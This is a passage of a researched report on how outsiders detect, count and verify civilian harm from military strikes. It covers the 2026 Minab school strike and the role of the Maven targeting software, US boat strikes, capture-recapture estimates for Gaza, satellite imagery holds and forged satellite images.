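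The officials said US intelligence had listed the site as a military compound years earlier and nobody corrected the entry. One analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. An official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years ago, but that the discovery did not reach the people developing targets. On the evidence so far, the warning never reached anyone who could have acted on it. Some accounts say it was ignored, but that is a different failure and would need a different fix.

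Time was also short. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list, and the Minab site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

### What Maven did and did not do

The site reached that list through the Maven Smart System, software made by the US company Palantir Technologies. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help staff plan and coordinate operations, including choosing targets. Preparing a list of proposed targets once took staff hours. People involved in the inquiry said that, before the Iran attack, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

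The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not say why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

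Both accounts could be true. Software can work as its contract specifies while its users believe it does an extra check, so no one does the check. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that it would have caught the Minab error, because the 2019 note was in a system that may not have fed Maven.

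The public evidence does not support the stronger claim, common in Iranian coverage, that an AI system chose the school. The wrong label predated Maven's role, and people still approved the target. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target before launch. Officials have not said publicly which of these reviewers looked at Minab, or for how long.

### The reviewers who were not there

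Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams in the year before the war. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that staff across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years.

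Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected sites. He said the lists were well known to be out of date while he worked there. The Biden administration had built up the staff, but the record on Minab was still wrong after several years of their work. The cuts removed one chance to catch the mistake, though the officials said it was unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site.

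These officials also had reasons to tell the story as they did. Some may have opposed the staffing cuts, and an account of many small errors spreads blame over many people. They said they were limited in what they could share, and no document has come out that could be used to check their account. Outside evidence supports parts of it. Satellite images confirm how long the changes had been visible, and the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the staffing cuts in May. So far, only the officials' statements support the claims about the 2019 note and the reliance on Maven.

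### What lawyers made of it

Some lawyers reached firm views on the Minab strike sooner than others, depending on how much they thought they needed to know about the planners. Two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch treated the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions. Later in March, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) set out the law and listed questions for the official investigation to answer.

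In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike, and another US attack the same day, were war crimes. The Los Angeles Times quotes the mission's finding that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for a UN inquiry and is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. A court would also have to establish what the individuals who saw the target file knew. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

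Set against the five tasks of an alarm, the two sources of evidence compare as follows.

| Task | Outsiders | Officials speaking anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Video of the ruined school on the first day, and 157 names by July | Knew almost at once that US weapons had hit the site, but not at first that it was a school |
| Locating | The exact building, with a time of about 11:15 to 11:30 am from witnesses and shadows | Added little in public |
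| Attributing | A Tomahawk on the neighbouring base (8 March), and the school hit during a salvo on the compound (27 March) | US forces probably responsible (5 March), then two Tomahawks on the school |
| Explaining | The building had visibly been a school for years, so misidentification was likely | An uncorrected record, a stranded note from 2019, hurried planning, reliance on Maven and no civilian-harm review |
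| Getting a response | A UN finding of probable war crimes, but no US admission | Details that lawmakers have used to demand the report, but no US admission |

Outsiders alone could have completed the first two rows and very nearly completed the third. Without the officials, the fourth row would contain only a sensible guess by a retired Air Force official.

### The unreleased report

Central Command commissioned a formal investigation in March, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised Congress transparency in May. On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. By September, officials involved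 were saying that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

Trump's statements became vaguer over the same period. In March he blamed Iran outright. In late June he told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report, that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that "I don't think it was us". In a Fox News interview on 14 July he doubted that anyone would ever "be able to say what happened there". According to US military officials, the military had by then known the answer for more than four months. The closest the United States has come to an official admission is a June statement, recorded by Airwars, that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

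In October The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the armed services committee, called the delay "disgraceful". Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the same committee, had already told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

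Both chambers put clauses in their drafts of the annual defence policy bill to force the report out. The House version, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, would make the Pentagon give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days begin only when the Pentagon declares the investigation finished, so it could easily put off the deadline by keeping the investigation open. Giving the report to the committee would also not make it available to the public or to the families in Minab. In October negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final text.

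The strike also figured in an effort to impeach Hegseth. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had lost his primary, brought a resolution with eight counts, mostly about the war with Iran. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) reports that the resolution cited the cutting of the civilian-harm office before the school strike. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to the Judiciary Committee, which in effect killed it. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* reports that Massie was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats. Hegseth called the effort a farce and a "political spectacle".

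After the midterms, a Persian-language article from Mehr News Agency noted that the Pentagon was still describing its inquiry as ongoing. A week later, more than eight months after the strike, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) began a new legal analysis from the evidence already available. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January, when their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the inquiry's report. That would give them the Pentagon's written record about the target file, which neither outside investigators nor the officials who talked to reporters have been able to show anyone.

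## How much harm do outsiders never see?

Outsiders could investigate the Minab strike because parents and teachers survived to describe it, Iranian media published videos despite an internet shutdown, the ruins were visible from space, and reporters in several countries kept working on the case. Most alarms also depend on a living witness or a camera, a way to send the material out, a physical trace, and someone looking into it. An alarm tends to come late or lack detail if one of these is missing, and there may be no alarm if several are.

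### When a condition is missing

Harm in remote places is hard for outsiders to see mainly because witnesses there are few or nobody hears them. Khan found nobody in Ramadi who knew of the strike that killed a child there. Villagers in Barang could describe many incidents, but United Nations counts included few of them. A remote attack is much easier to reconstruct if its victims can talk. In March 2026, Ecuadorian soldiers burned three properties in San Martín, a rural settlement on the Colombian border, during a joint operation with the United States. Ecuador said the target was an armed group. Human Rights Watch's *US/Ecuador* (2026) found no credible link to any such group and concluded that one property was apparently a dairy farm. Part of its evidence came from farm workers whom the soldiers had tortured and then released.

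If witnesses survive and keep their files, an internet blackout usually delays an alarm rather than preventing it. The alarm over Minab was delayed in this way. The delay still does harm because people lose phones and delete videos, and in the meantime the government that cut the connection largely decides which pictures the world sees.

Closing a territory to reporters hides less harm if residents can still film. For the first two years of the Gaza war, Israel let foreign journalists in only on escorted visits, but Palestinian reporters and families posted enough information for Airwars to gather the names of thousands of casualties.

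In a short, intense air campaign, attacks come faster than people can record them. Qadirli's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* examines ACLED's data on Israel's 12-day bombing of Iran in June 2025. ACLED estimates how many people live near each attack, which it calls exposure. Two days of strikes on Tehran's District 5 exposed about 752,000 people, with no reported deaths. Two days of strikes on District 1 exposed about 456,000 people and reportedly killed 62 on one day and 80 on the other. The District 5 figure may be correct, since a missile can hit an empty office, but it would also be zero if nobody had reported the deaths. Investigators also had little time to go back and check, because Iran's government killed large numbers of protesters in January 2026 and the next war began in February.

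### Strikes at sea

The US campaign against small boats leaves outsiders with little of the evidence they rely on. On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed all 11 people aboard. The campaign spread to the eastern Pacific that October. President Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which his administration has labelled terrorist organisations. Many specialists in the laws of war reject that claim and call the strikes extrajudicial killings.

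WOLA (2025), a human rights group in Washington that works on Latin America, keeps a running tally that stood at 249 dead in 70 attacks on 74 boats on 30 November 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reports a strike that killed six people that day and gives a total of at least 246 deaths.

The tallies agree closely because they all rely on official announcements. After an attack, officials post a short video and state the ocean, the number of dead and the number of survivors. They do not give the exact location, name the victims or offer evidence that the boat carried drugs. Isacson and Walsh (2026), in the WOLA report *Killing Spree*, could not say whether the announcements cover every strike. The Pentagon's watchdog also relied on government statements for its public count of 19 boats and 56 deaths between April and June (Lead Inspector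 General, *Operation Southern Spear*, 2026). US Southern Command, which runs military operations in the region, had told the watchdog's staff that it could not provide an accounting fit for release.

Airwars records the strikes too, but it has to start from the same announcements. Its *Caribbean Sea* lists two to eight deaths for 21 June 2026. Southern Command said that it had killed two men and that six others had survived, and rescuers did not report finding any of the six. WOLA counts all eight as dead. The figures differ because the two groups count missing people differently, and neither has independent evidence of what happened to the six.

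At sea, the attacking force supplies facts that outsiders usually have to work out, such as when it attacked and that it was responsible. Outsiders still have to find out who died, which a neighbour could have told them on land. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, says in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) that "the ocean swallows up all the information we would usually rely on".

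Airwars' *Major investigation names 20 victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) describes how dozens of journalists from Latin America and the Caribbean spent months tracing victims through coastal towns. The reporters had few clues to where a boat had set out from, and relatives feared the cartels, the police and their own governments. Prosecutors struggled to identify bodies that washed ashore because official inquiries had stalled for fear of American reprisals. The victims whom reporters could trace included a bus driver, a motorcycle taxi driver and men who fished for a living. Those with ties to the drug trade were at its lowest level. By September 2026, outsiders had named 26 of the 227 people killed in the strikes, or about 11 per cent, whereas Airwars named nearly everyone killed at Minab.

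In one important case, outsiders also used public material, including details that officials had released, to discover a long delay in a rescue search. On 30 December 2025, US forces attacked three boats, and eight men jumped into the sea and were never found. Southern Command said it had immediately notified the Coast Guard. Airwars saw daylight in the video and suspected a long delay. The Coast Guard later disclosed that its search plane had flown from Sacramento, California. Unlike the aircraft that carry out the strikes, this plane broadcast its position. Researchers traced its flight to Costa Rica on a free tracking website and estimated the site of the attack from a map that Colombia's president had posted online. Airwars' *How flight tracking data explains failed maritime rescue efforts* (2026) puts the gap between the strike and the earliest realistic start of the search at 39 to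 47 hours.

The flight data cannot show when Southern Command made the call, so its claim to have given immediate notice could be literally true. Outsiders also depended on Southern Command for the death toll. The first reports said that three people had died that day, and the figure rose to 11 only after the command's spokesman gave The Intercept new numbers, according to an article archived by Airwars.

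### The follow-up strike

The most serious allegation about the campaign came from inside the government. The first public account of the 2 September attack was a statement and an edited video that Trump posted. Eight days later, The Intercept's *U.S. Attacked Boat Near Venezuela Multiple Times to Kill Survivors* (2025) cited two American officials who said US forces had killed people who survived the initial strike.

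The story attracted little attention until late November, when the Washington Post published a fuller account, also from people familiar with the operation. According to the text Airwars archived, commanders watching a live drone feed saw two men clinging to the wreck, and the officer in charge ordered another strike. The Intercept (2025) then reported, citing three government sources and a senior lawmaker, that about 45 minutes had passed between the two strikes. The article named Admiral Frank Bradley as the officer who gave the order, and The Intercept was the first outlet to identify the legal adviser he had consulted. The Pentagon eventually admitted the killings and let members of Congress see the footage.

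A perfect casualty count would not have exposed any of this, because eleven people died whether the first missile killed all of them or only nine. Outsiders needed to know the order of events, which was recorded on a classified video and remembered by the people who had watched it.

The officials did not settle why the second strike happened. Sources told AP for *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors, still launched follow-on strike* (2025) that it was meant to sink the vessel. The Post's sources said the commander was carrying out Hegseth's instructions, while the Defense Department and some Republicans in Congress argued that the survivors might still have been in the fight. Sources also disclosed that a senior officer had acknowledged in a classified briefing that some of the 11 might have been victims of human trafficking. Yet two officials told The Intercept for *Total Whitewash*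 (2026) that the Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 counted no civilians killed in the boat strikes.

### Attacks that nobody announced

The public tally may be incomplete, judging by the cases of three Ecuadorian fishing boats. The crews of two of them, La Negra Francisca Duarte II and the Don Maca, say that armed drones attacked them in March 2026, and that armed Americans in military-style uniforms then detained them and handed them to the Salvadoran coast guard. CTV News notes that neither attack was among those the US military had announced. The Defense Department and the US Coast Guard deny responsibility.

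Human Rights Watch interviewed 13 survivors and compared their accounts with tracking data from the fishing fleet. The captain of a passing boat had photographed one of the vessels still burning about eight hours after the attack (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The organisation concluded that US authorities most likely took part in the attacks or knew about them, which falls well short of proving that they launched the drones. In November, the crew of La Negra Francisca Duarte II sued the US government for 5 million dollars (Rios, *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*).

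The third boat, the Fiorella, vanished on 20 January with eight men. Two crew members who were out in a skiff saw a column of smoke in its direction, Common Dreams reports, citing Amnesty International. Another fishing boat rescued the pair two days later. The evidence in the Fiorella's case is therefore distant smoke and a lost tracking signal. The crews of the other two boats came home, and their accounts support a lawsuit and much of a 94-page report.

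Outsiders can also lose interest. Axios' *U.S. keeps bombing boats in Caribbean with little public scrutiny* (2026) reported in May that attention had largely faded although the strikes continued. Isacson and Walsh explain that each video looks so much like the last that editors find little new to report. Almost every strike kills one to four people.

### Why small incidents go missing

An attack that kills one person is much less likely to become known than one that kills 50. It puts fewer bodies in the morgue, leaves fewer mourners to post about it and often does too little damage to appear on a satellite image. Suppose each death independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing a report that reaches outsiders. The chance that outsiders hear of a strike that kills n people is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 per cent for one death and more than 99 per cent for 50.

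| People killed | Chance that outsiders hear of the strike |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99% |

In a hypothetical war with 100 strikes that kill one person each and two that kill 50 each, outsiders would probably find both large strikes and about ten of the small ones. They would record about 110 of the 200 deaths but only about 12 of the 102 strikes. They would also conclude that large strikes caused about nine-tenths of the deaths, when the true share is half. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because they assume that each death in a strike has an independent chance of being reported. A real missile may kill everyone who would have reported the other deaths.

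Khan and Gopal avoided this bias in their ground survey in Iraq by visiting every bombed site instead of waiting for reports. The deadly strikes they matched to the Coalition killed fewer than four civilians each on average. An investigator who followed up only the worst reports would have missed most of these deaths and might have thought the bombing was much more precise than it was.

### Estimating the deaths on no list

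Investigators can rarely visit every site, but statisticians can compare incomplete lists of deaths to estimate how many are missing from all of them. The method, capture-recapture, comes from the study of animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population was in the first catch.

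Suppose one group has the names of 400 people killed in a war and another group, working separately, has 300. When they compare lists, 150 names appear on both. Half of the second list is therefore on the first, which suggests that the first list contains half of all the dead. The estimate is:

total = (400 × 300) ÷ 150 = 800

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 different people, so an estimated 250 are on neither.

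The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists of war dead often violate this assumption. If both groups read the same Facebook pages, the same well-known victims will appear on both lists, and the estimate will be too low. An overlap of 200 instead of 150, for example, would cut the estimate to 600 even though the number of deaths had not changed.

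Other errors push the estimate up. If different spellings of Arabic names hid 30 of the 150 matches, the overlap would fall to 120 and the estimate would rise to 1,000. The same happens if people avoid reporting a death twice, for instance when a family that has already registered it with a hospital doesn't fill in a second form.

The method also leaves out people who had no chance of being on either list. If another 200 people died in villages that neither group could reach, the estimate would still be 800, but the true toll would be 1,000.

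### The undercount in Gaza

Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gaza in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024*, published in the medical journal the Lancet. They used three lists: the health ministry's hospital records, the ministry's online form for families to report deaths, and obituaries on social media. After removing duplicates, they matched people across the lists by name and other details. With a third list, they could test models in which some pairs of lists overlapped more or less than chance would predict, which is not possible with only two.

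"Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024", a paper in The Lancet, estimated that 64,260 people died of injuries in the first nine months of the war (95 per cent confidence interval 55,298 to 78,525). The Gaza Health Ministry's toll for the period was 37,877, about 41 per cent lower. Among the dead whose age and sex were recorded, 59 per cent were women, children or people aged 65 and over.

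The ministry's list lacked nearly half of the people whose families had mourned them online, so an undercount is easy to believe. Its exact size is less certain. Kevin McConway, a statistician who took no part in the study, told the news agency AFP that estimates from incomplete data are bound to be uncertain, though he found these reasonably convincing.

The estimate could be too high if the ministry offered its online form largely for deaths the hospitals had missed, because the overlap between those two lists would then be too small. The models can correct for a link between two lists, but not for something that kept people off all three, such as a whole family dying under rubble. That would make the estimate too low. The study also could not separate fighters from civilians, so its total is not a count of unlawful or even civilian deaths. It left out people who died of disease, hunger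 or lack of medical care.

A household survey provides a check that does not depend on the lists. Mike Spagat, who had assessed the earlier Airwars comparison, worked with colleagues and Palestinian interviewers to survey 2,000 households in Gaza around the start of 2025. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, when the ministry's toll was about 45,800, or 39 per cent lower. That shortfall is close to the Lancet figure, and the survey method has different weaknesses. The interviewers could not enter some areas, though they reached people displaced from them, and they could not question households in which everyone had died.

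### Harms that leave no victim to speak

Capture-recapture estimates uncounted deaths, but some failures have no victims yet. The wrong entry for the Minab school was in American files for years before it led to any deaths. Outsiders could see that the building was a school but couldn't know that it was on a target list. If a reviewer had removed it from the list the night before the attack, the public would probably never have heard of the mistake, and neither would anyone checking whether other schools were wrongly listed.

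Near misses of this kind usually come to light through people inside the force. In August 2007, a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were real. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. No one was hurt, and the public learned of it because officers told the newspaper Military Times.

Looser targeting rules eventually produce victims, but the victims cannot see the rules. A rise in deaths might come from heavier fighting, worse intelligence or a commander's new freedom to accept more civilian casualties. In the boat campaign, the legal opinion that defines permissible targets is secret. An official who had read it told Turse that US forces had killed people outside even its limits, but Southern Command denies this. Outsiders got a hint of how broad the definition had become when a Southern Command spokesperson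 told the journalists tracing the victims that the targets included the "enablers" of alleged narco-terrorists.

Falsified reports are even harder to detect from outside, because they may match what the public already believes. In 1969 and 1970 the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, a neutral country. News of the bombing leaked early, but the public did not learn until 1973 that the Air Force had kept false records of it. That year Major Hal Knight, who had supervised a radar crew guiding the bombers, told the Senate that he had burned the real target data and reported strikes in South Vietnam instead.

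## How can an armed force hide or discredit outside evidence?

Major Knight's false reports hid the bombing of Cambodia in the Air Force's own records. False internal records are not enough when outsiders already have videos, photographs or witnesses. In that case, a force can cut off the supply of evidence, circulate forgeries, or persuade people to doubt evidence that is true. Others often help, sometimes unintentionally, including companies with military contracts, social media platforms and even the government of the country under attack.

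### Cutting off satellite images

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. Many newsrooms relied on its images in the first days of the Iran war. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations centre in Kuwait, and CNN published images of the site before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. Reporters also used Planet's images to investigate the Minab school strike, but the company then began to withhold new ones.

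| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 9 to 11 March (accounts differ) | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld all images taken since about 9 March indefinitely, apart from some it chose to release |
| Early July | Reopened images of nearly 800 sites in Iran |
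| November | Had restored access to the Middle East only in part |

In March a Planet spokesperson said that no government had directed the company to restrict its imagery, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. TRT World's *Satellite firms reportedly restrict access to Middle East imagery*, which relays The Economist, reports that the Trump administration had pressed satellite firms in private. In April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". Vantor, the other large American supplier, also restricted its images but said that it was following its own policies and that nobody had ordered it to.

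US law gives the government a stronger tool, which it did not use. Since 1992, every American company that runs imaging satellites has needed a licence from NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency. The licence lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally invoked it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Since 2020, the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, but a company that agrees to a request can withhold images well beyond those limits.

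Planet also had commercial reasons to agree. Defence and intelligence contracts brought in nearly 60 per cent of its revenue in one recent quarter, according to Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026). Bill Greer, who used to work for Vantor's predecessor and co-founded a non-profit satellite project, told the BBC that when a company's largest customer is also its regulator, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin" (Murphy, in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*).

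### Was there a good security reason?

Planet said in March that it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied troops and civilians. In April, according to TheWrap, Planet said that the government had cited safety and operational security. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told the BBC that Iran has few surveillance satellites, so commercial images would help it choose targets and check whether its strikes had worked.

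Critics mostly accepted the need for a delay but not for an indefinite one. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week hold already solved the targeting problem. He guessed that embarrassment over what the images had revealed led to the longer hold. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, thought the decision affected the American public's ability to understand events more than it affected the battlefield (Gohd, 2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

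Critics also argued that Iran could get images elsewhere. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used an American company's images, but several news organisations reported that Iranian forces had received targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American firms stopped selling images of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered them (Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026)). Harrison himself expected such restrictions to become more common and less effective.

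The security argument supports a delay of days or weeks, but not a hold of three months. Aircraft and missile launchers move, so an old picture of them is little use to an attacker, and fixed bases are hard to hide from a government that can buy images abroad. An attacker deciding whether to bomb a radar again also needs a recent picture. The first ceasefire began four days after Planet announced the hold, which makes its length even harder to explain. The argument is weaker still for Gaza. The government may have had reasons it did not publish, but the Pentagon declined to comment.

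Planet's July restoration of access to its images was only partial. Kener (2026), writing in Russian for the Israeli outlet Channel 7, reports that Planet reopened about 250,000 images. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) describes the embargo as over, but LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting, notes that the limits remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza.

The new headlines about restrictions in November and December did not describe a new cutoff. Militarnyi, Euronews and the Israeli site NEWSru repeated much the same story that the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs had told in a New York Times opinion piece on 11 November. By then Planet had restored some access. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes the one new development in that piece, which was that the House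 Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Such a plan could give officials more influence over what those companies sell to everyone else.

### What investigators lost

If the missiles had hit the Minab school on 25 March instead of 28 February, ordinary customers would probably have waited until July for Planet's pictures of the damage, because the company would have made its 14-day delay indefinite before the 14 days were up. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute.

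Reporters found other sources of satellite images. Airbus, the European manufacturer, sells high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars each, and the European Space Agency provides coarser ones for free. Christoph Koettl of the New York Times told the BBC that he could not make out vehicles in the agency's images. Bellingcat built a tool that uses radar data from a European satellite to find probable damage across Iran and the Gulf. Radar works through cloud and smoke, but the data is too coarse to identify a weapon or show whether a damaged building was a school.

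Aid agencies also lost access to the images. Oxfam's staff could not reach water systems in Gaza, so the charity had used satellite images to check whether they were still standing and then to plan which equipment to send in.

Emily Tripp of Airwars told CJR that people with the power to act increasingly required expensive satellite images before they would believe an account of harm. If so, a government can weaken survivors' testimony without contradicting it, by withholding the images that officials expect to see with it.

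### Shutdowns, arrests and deleted videos

Iran's government cut off its people's internet access, which hid harm that foreign forces were doing to them. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Iranians posted widely about the attacks, and the government began restricting access only towards the second week, according to Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group. It imposed a near-total blackout during the protests at the start of 2026 and continued it into the war that followed. By May, the Columbia Journalism Review was calling the blackout the longest in history.

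Pro-government Telegram channels kept publishing videos throughout, so outsiders relied more on material from a government that was at war with the force it was accusing, as they did in the Minab case.

Arrests can stop people from filming. Michigan Public, which carries reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, says that Qatar arrested more than 300 people in early March for filming and for spreading "misleading" information. Police in Abu Dhabi reported 375 arrests on similar grounds. Jim Krane of Rice University thought the Gulf states were partly defending their reputation as safe places to live and invest. They were not trying to protect the American or Israeli air forces. Such arrests can do more lasting damage than a shutdown, because when people are afraid to film, there is no footage for investigators to find later.

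Social media platforms also remove evidence, usually for reasons unrelated to any particular war. They ban graphic violence and terrorist propaganda and use software to find it. In 2017, YouTube's software removed large numbers of videos that Syrians had posted of attacks on their towns. For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos that it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619, or 11 per cent, were gone.

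That figure probably understates the problem, because it counts only items a researcher had already found. Software can now delete a video within seconds of its upload, before anyone outside has seen it. Platforms have good reasons to limit the spread of execution videos, but they could keep such material in a closed archive for investigators instead of destroying it, as Human Rights Watch proposed.

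### Forged images

During the war with Iran, the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, published before-and-after satellite pictures of an American radar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site that credits the story to Wired, reports that the forger used Google's Gemini AI to alter a year-old satellite image of a site in Bahrain. Independent analysts quickly exposed the forgery by comparing it with older images. The same objects appeared in the same positions in both pictures, which would be very unlikely if they were taken at different times.

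The other documented technique hides damage instead of inventing it. According to Ynet, Iranians used AI to remove craters and burn marks from genuine commercial satellite images of bombed air bases and of oil refining sites around Abadan, then circulated the edited images. Ynet does not name the people responsible, so the evidence that this was an official operation is weaker than the evidence that the images were fake.

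Both examples concern military or industrial damage, and neither invented nor concealed civilian deaths. But the same method would work just as well on a crater beside a school. A picture of an intact building might be enough to stop a busy legislator from asking further questions.

Amir Farhand, who founded the Australian mapping platform Soar.Atlas, told the BBC that he had seen a "massive spike" in fake satellite images during the war, but he gave no count. Some of the increase might reflect closer attention, but forgers did have a better opportunity than usual. Analysts exposed the Bahrain fake by comparing it with real pictures, which takes longer or becomes impossible when recent ones are unavailable. The restrictions on satellite images may therefore have helped Iranian forgers as well as hindering Iranian targeters.

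A government that publishes fakes may also publish genuine pictures. Iran released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on U.S. and partner facilities. Washington Post reporters overlaid them on older Planet images and newer, coarser European ones, and found no sign of tampering. The Iranian images and a separate search of Planet's archive helped the reporters identify 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Reporters who rejected all Iranian images because of the fake radar would have missed most of this damage, but they still had to check the images to avoid publishing the fake.

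### Casting doubt on true evidence

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on camera can claim the recording is fake. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched a video about it. The researchers wrote the politician's response and varied it between groups. In some versions the politician claimed that the story was misinformation and that nobody could tell what was true any more. In others the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally. The remaining groups saw an apology or no response. The researchers then measured support for the politician.

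Both kinds of false claim increased support among members of both parties when participants had read about the scandal. They worked better than apologising or staying silent. They had little effect on participants who had watched a video, and they did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

These experiments concern political scandals, so they are only indirect evidence about military harm. If the pattern carries over, a survivor's written account would be easier to dismiss than footage of the strike, which would put survivors at a disadvantage in places where nobody could film. Video may have lost some of its advantage since the experiments, which took place before convincing AI-generated video was widely available. Participants also judged politicians from their own country, while a voter judging an air strike may know nothing about the place and may want to think well of the national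 air force.

Military denials also tend to take another form, in which the force can concede that a video is genuine and still dispute whose weapon it shows, who was inside the building or what the crew knew. President Trump, for example, blamed Iran for the Minab strike but did not call the pictures of the ruined school fake. The experiments did not test such denials, which are harder to refute with a picture.

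### When outsiders are wrong

Denials are also persuasive because outsiders sometimes make serious mistakes. On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion killed people sheltering in the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. The Gaza health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and soon gave a toll of about 500. Major news organisations put the claim in their headlines. Israel said a rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, had misfired, but the group denied it.

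Pictures taken the next morning showed a small crater, burnt cars and hospital buildings still standing, which did not fit a large aerial bomb. The ministry lowered its death toll to 471, while American intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300 deaths. Within about a week, the Associated Press and several other organisations had concluded that a misfired Palestinian rocket was the most likely cause. On 23 October the New York Times admitted in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas.

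The New York Times' visual investigators then cast doubt on part of the evidence for a misfired rocket. Israeli officials and several news organisations had pointed to a live broadcast that showed a projectile breaking up in the sky just before the explosion. The investigators traced its path and concluded that it had come from Israel and exploded about two miles from the hospital, so it was probably unrelated. They did not conclude that Israel had hit the hospital, and a misfired rocket was still possible.

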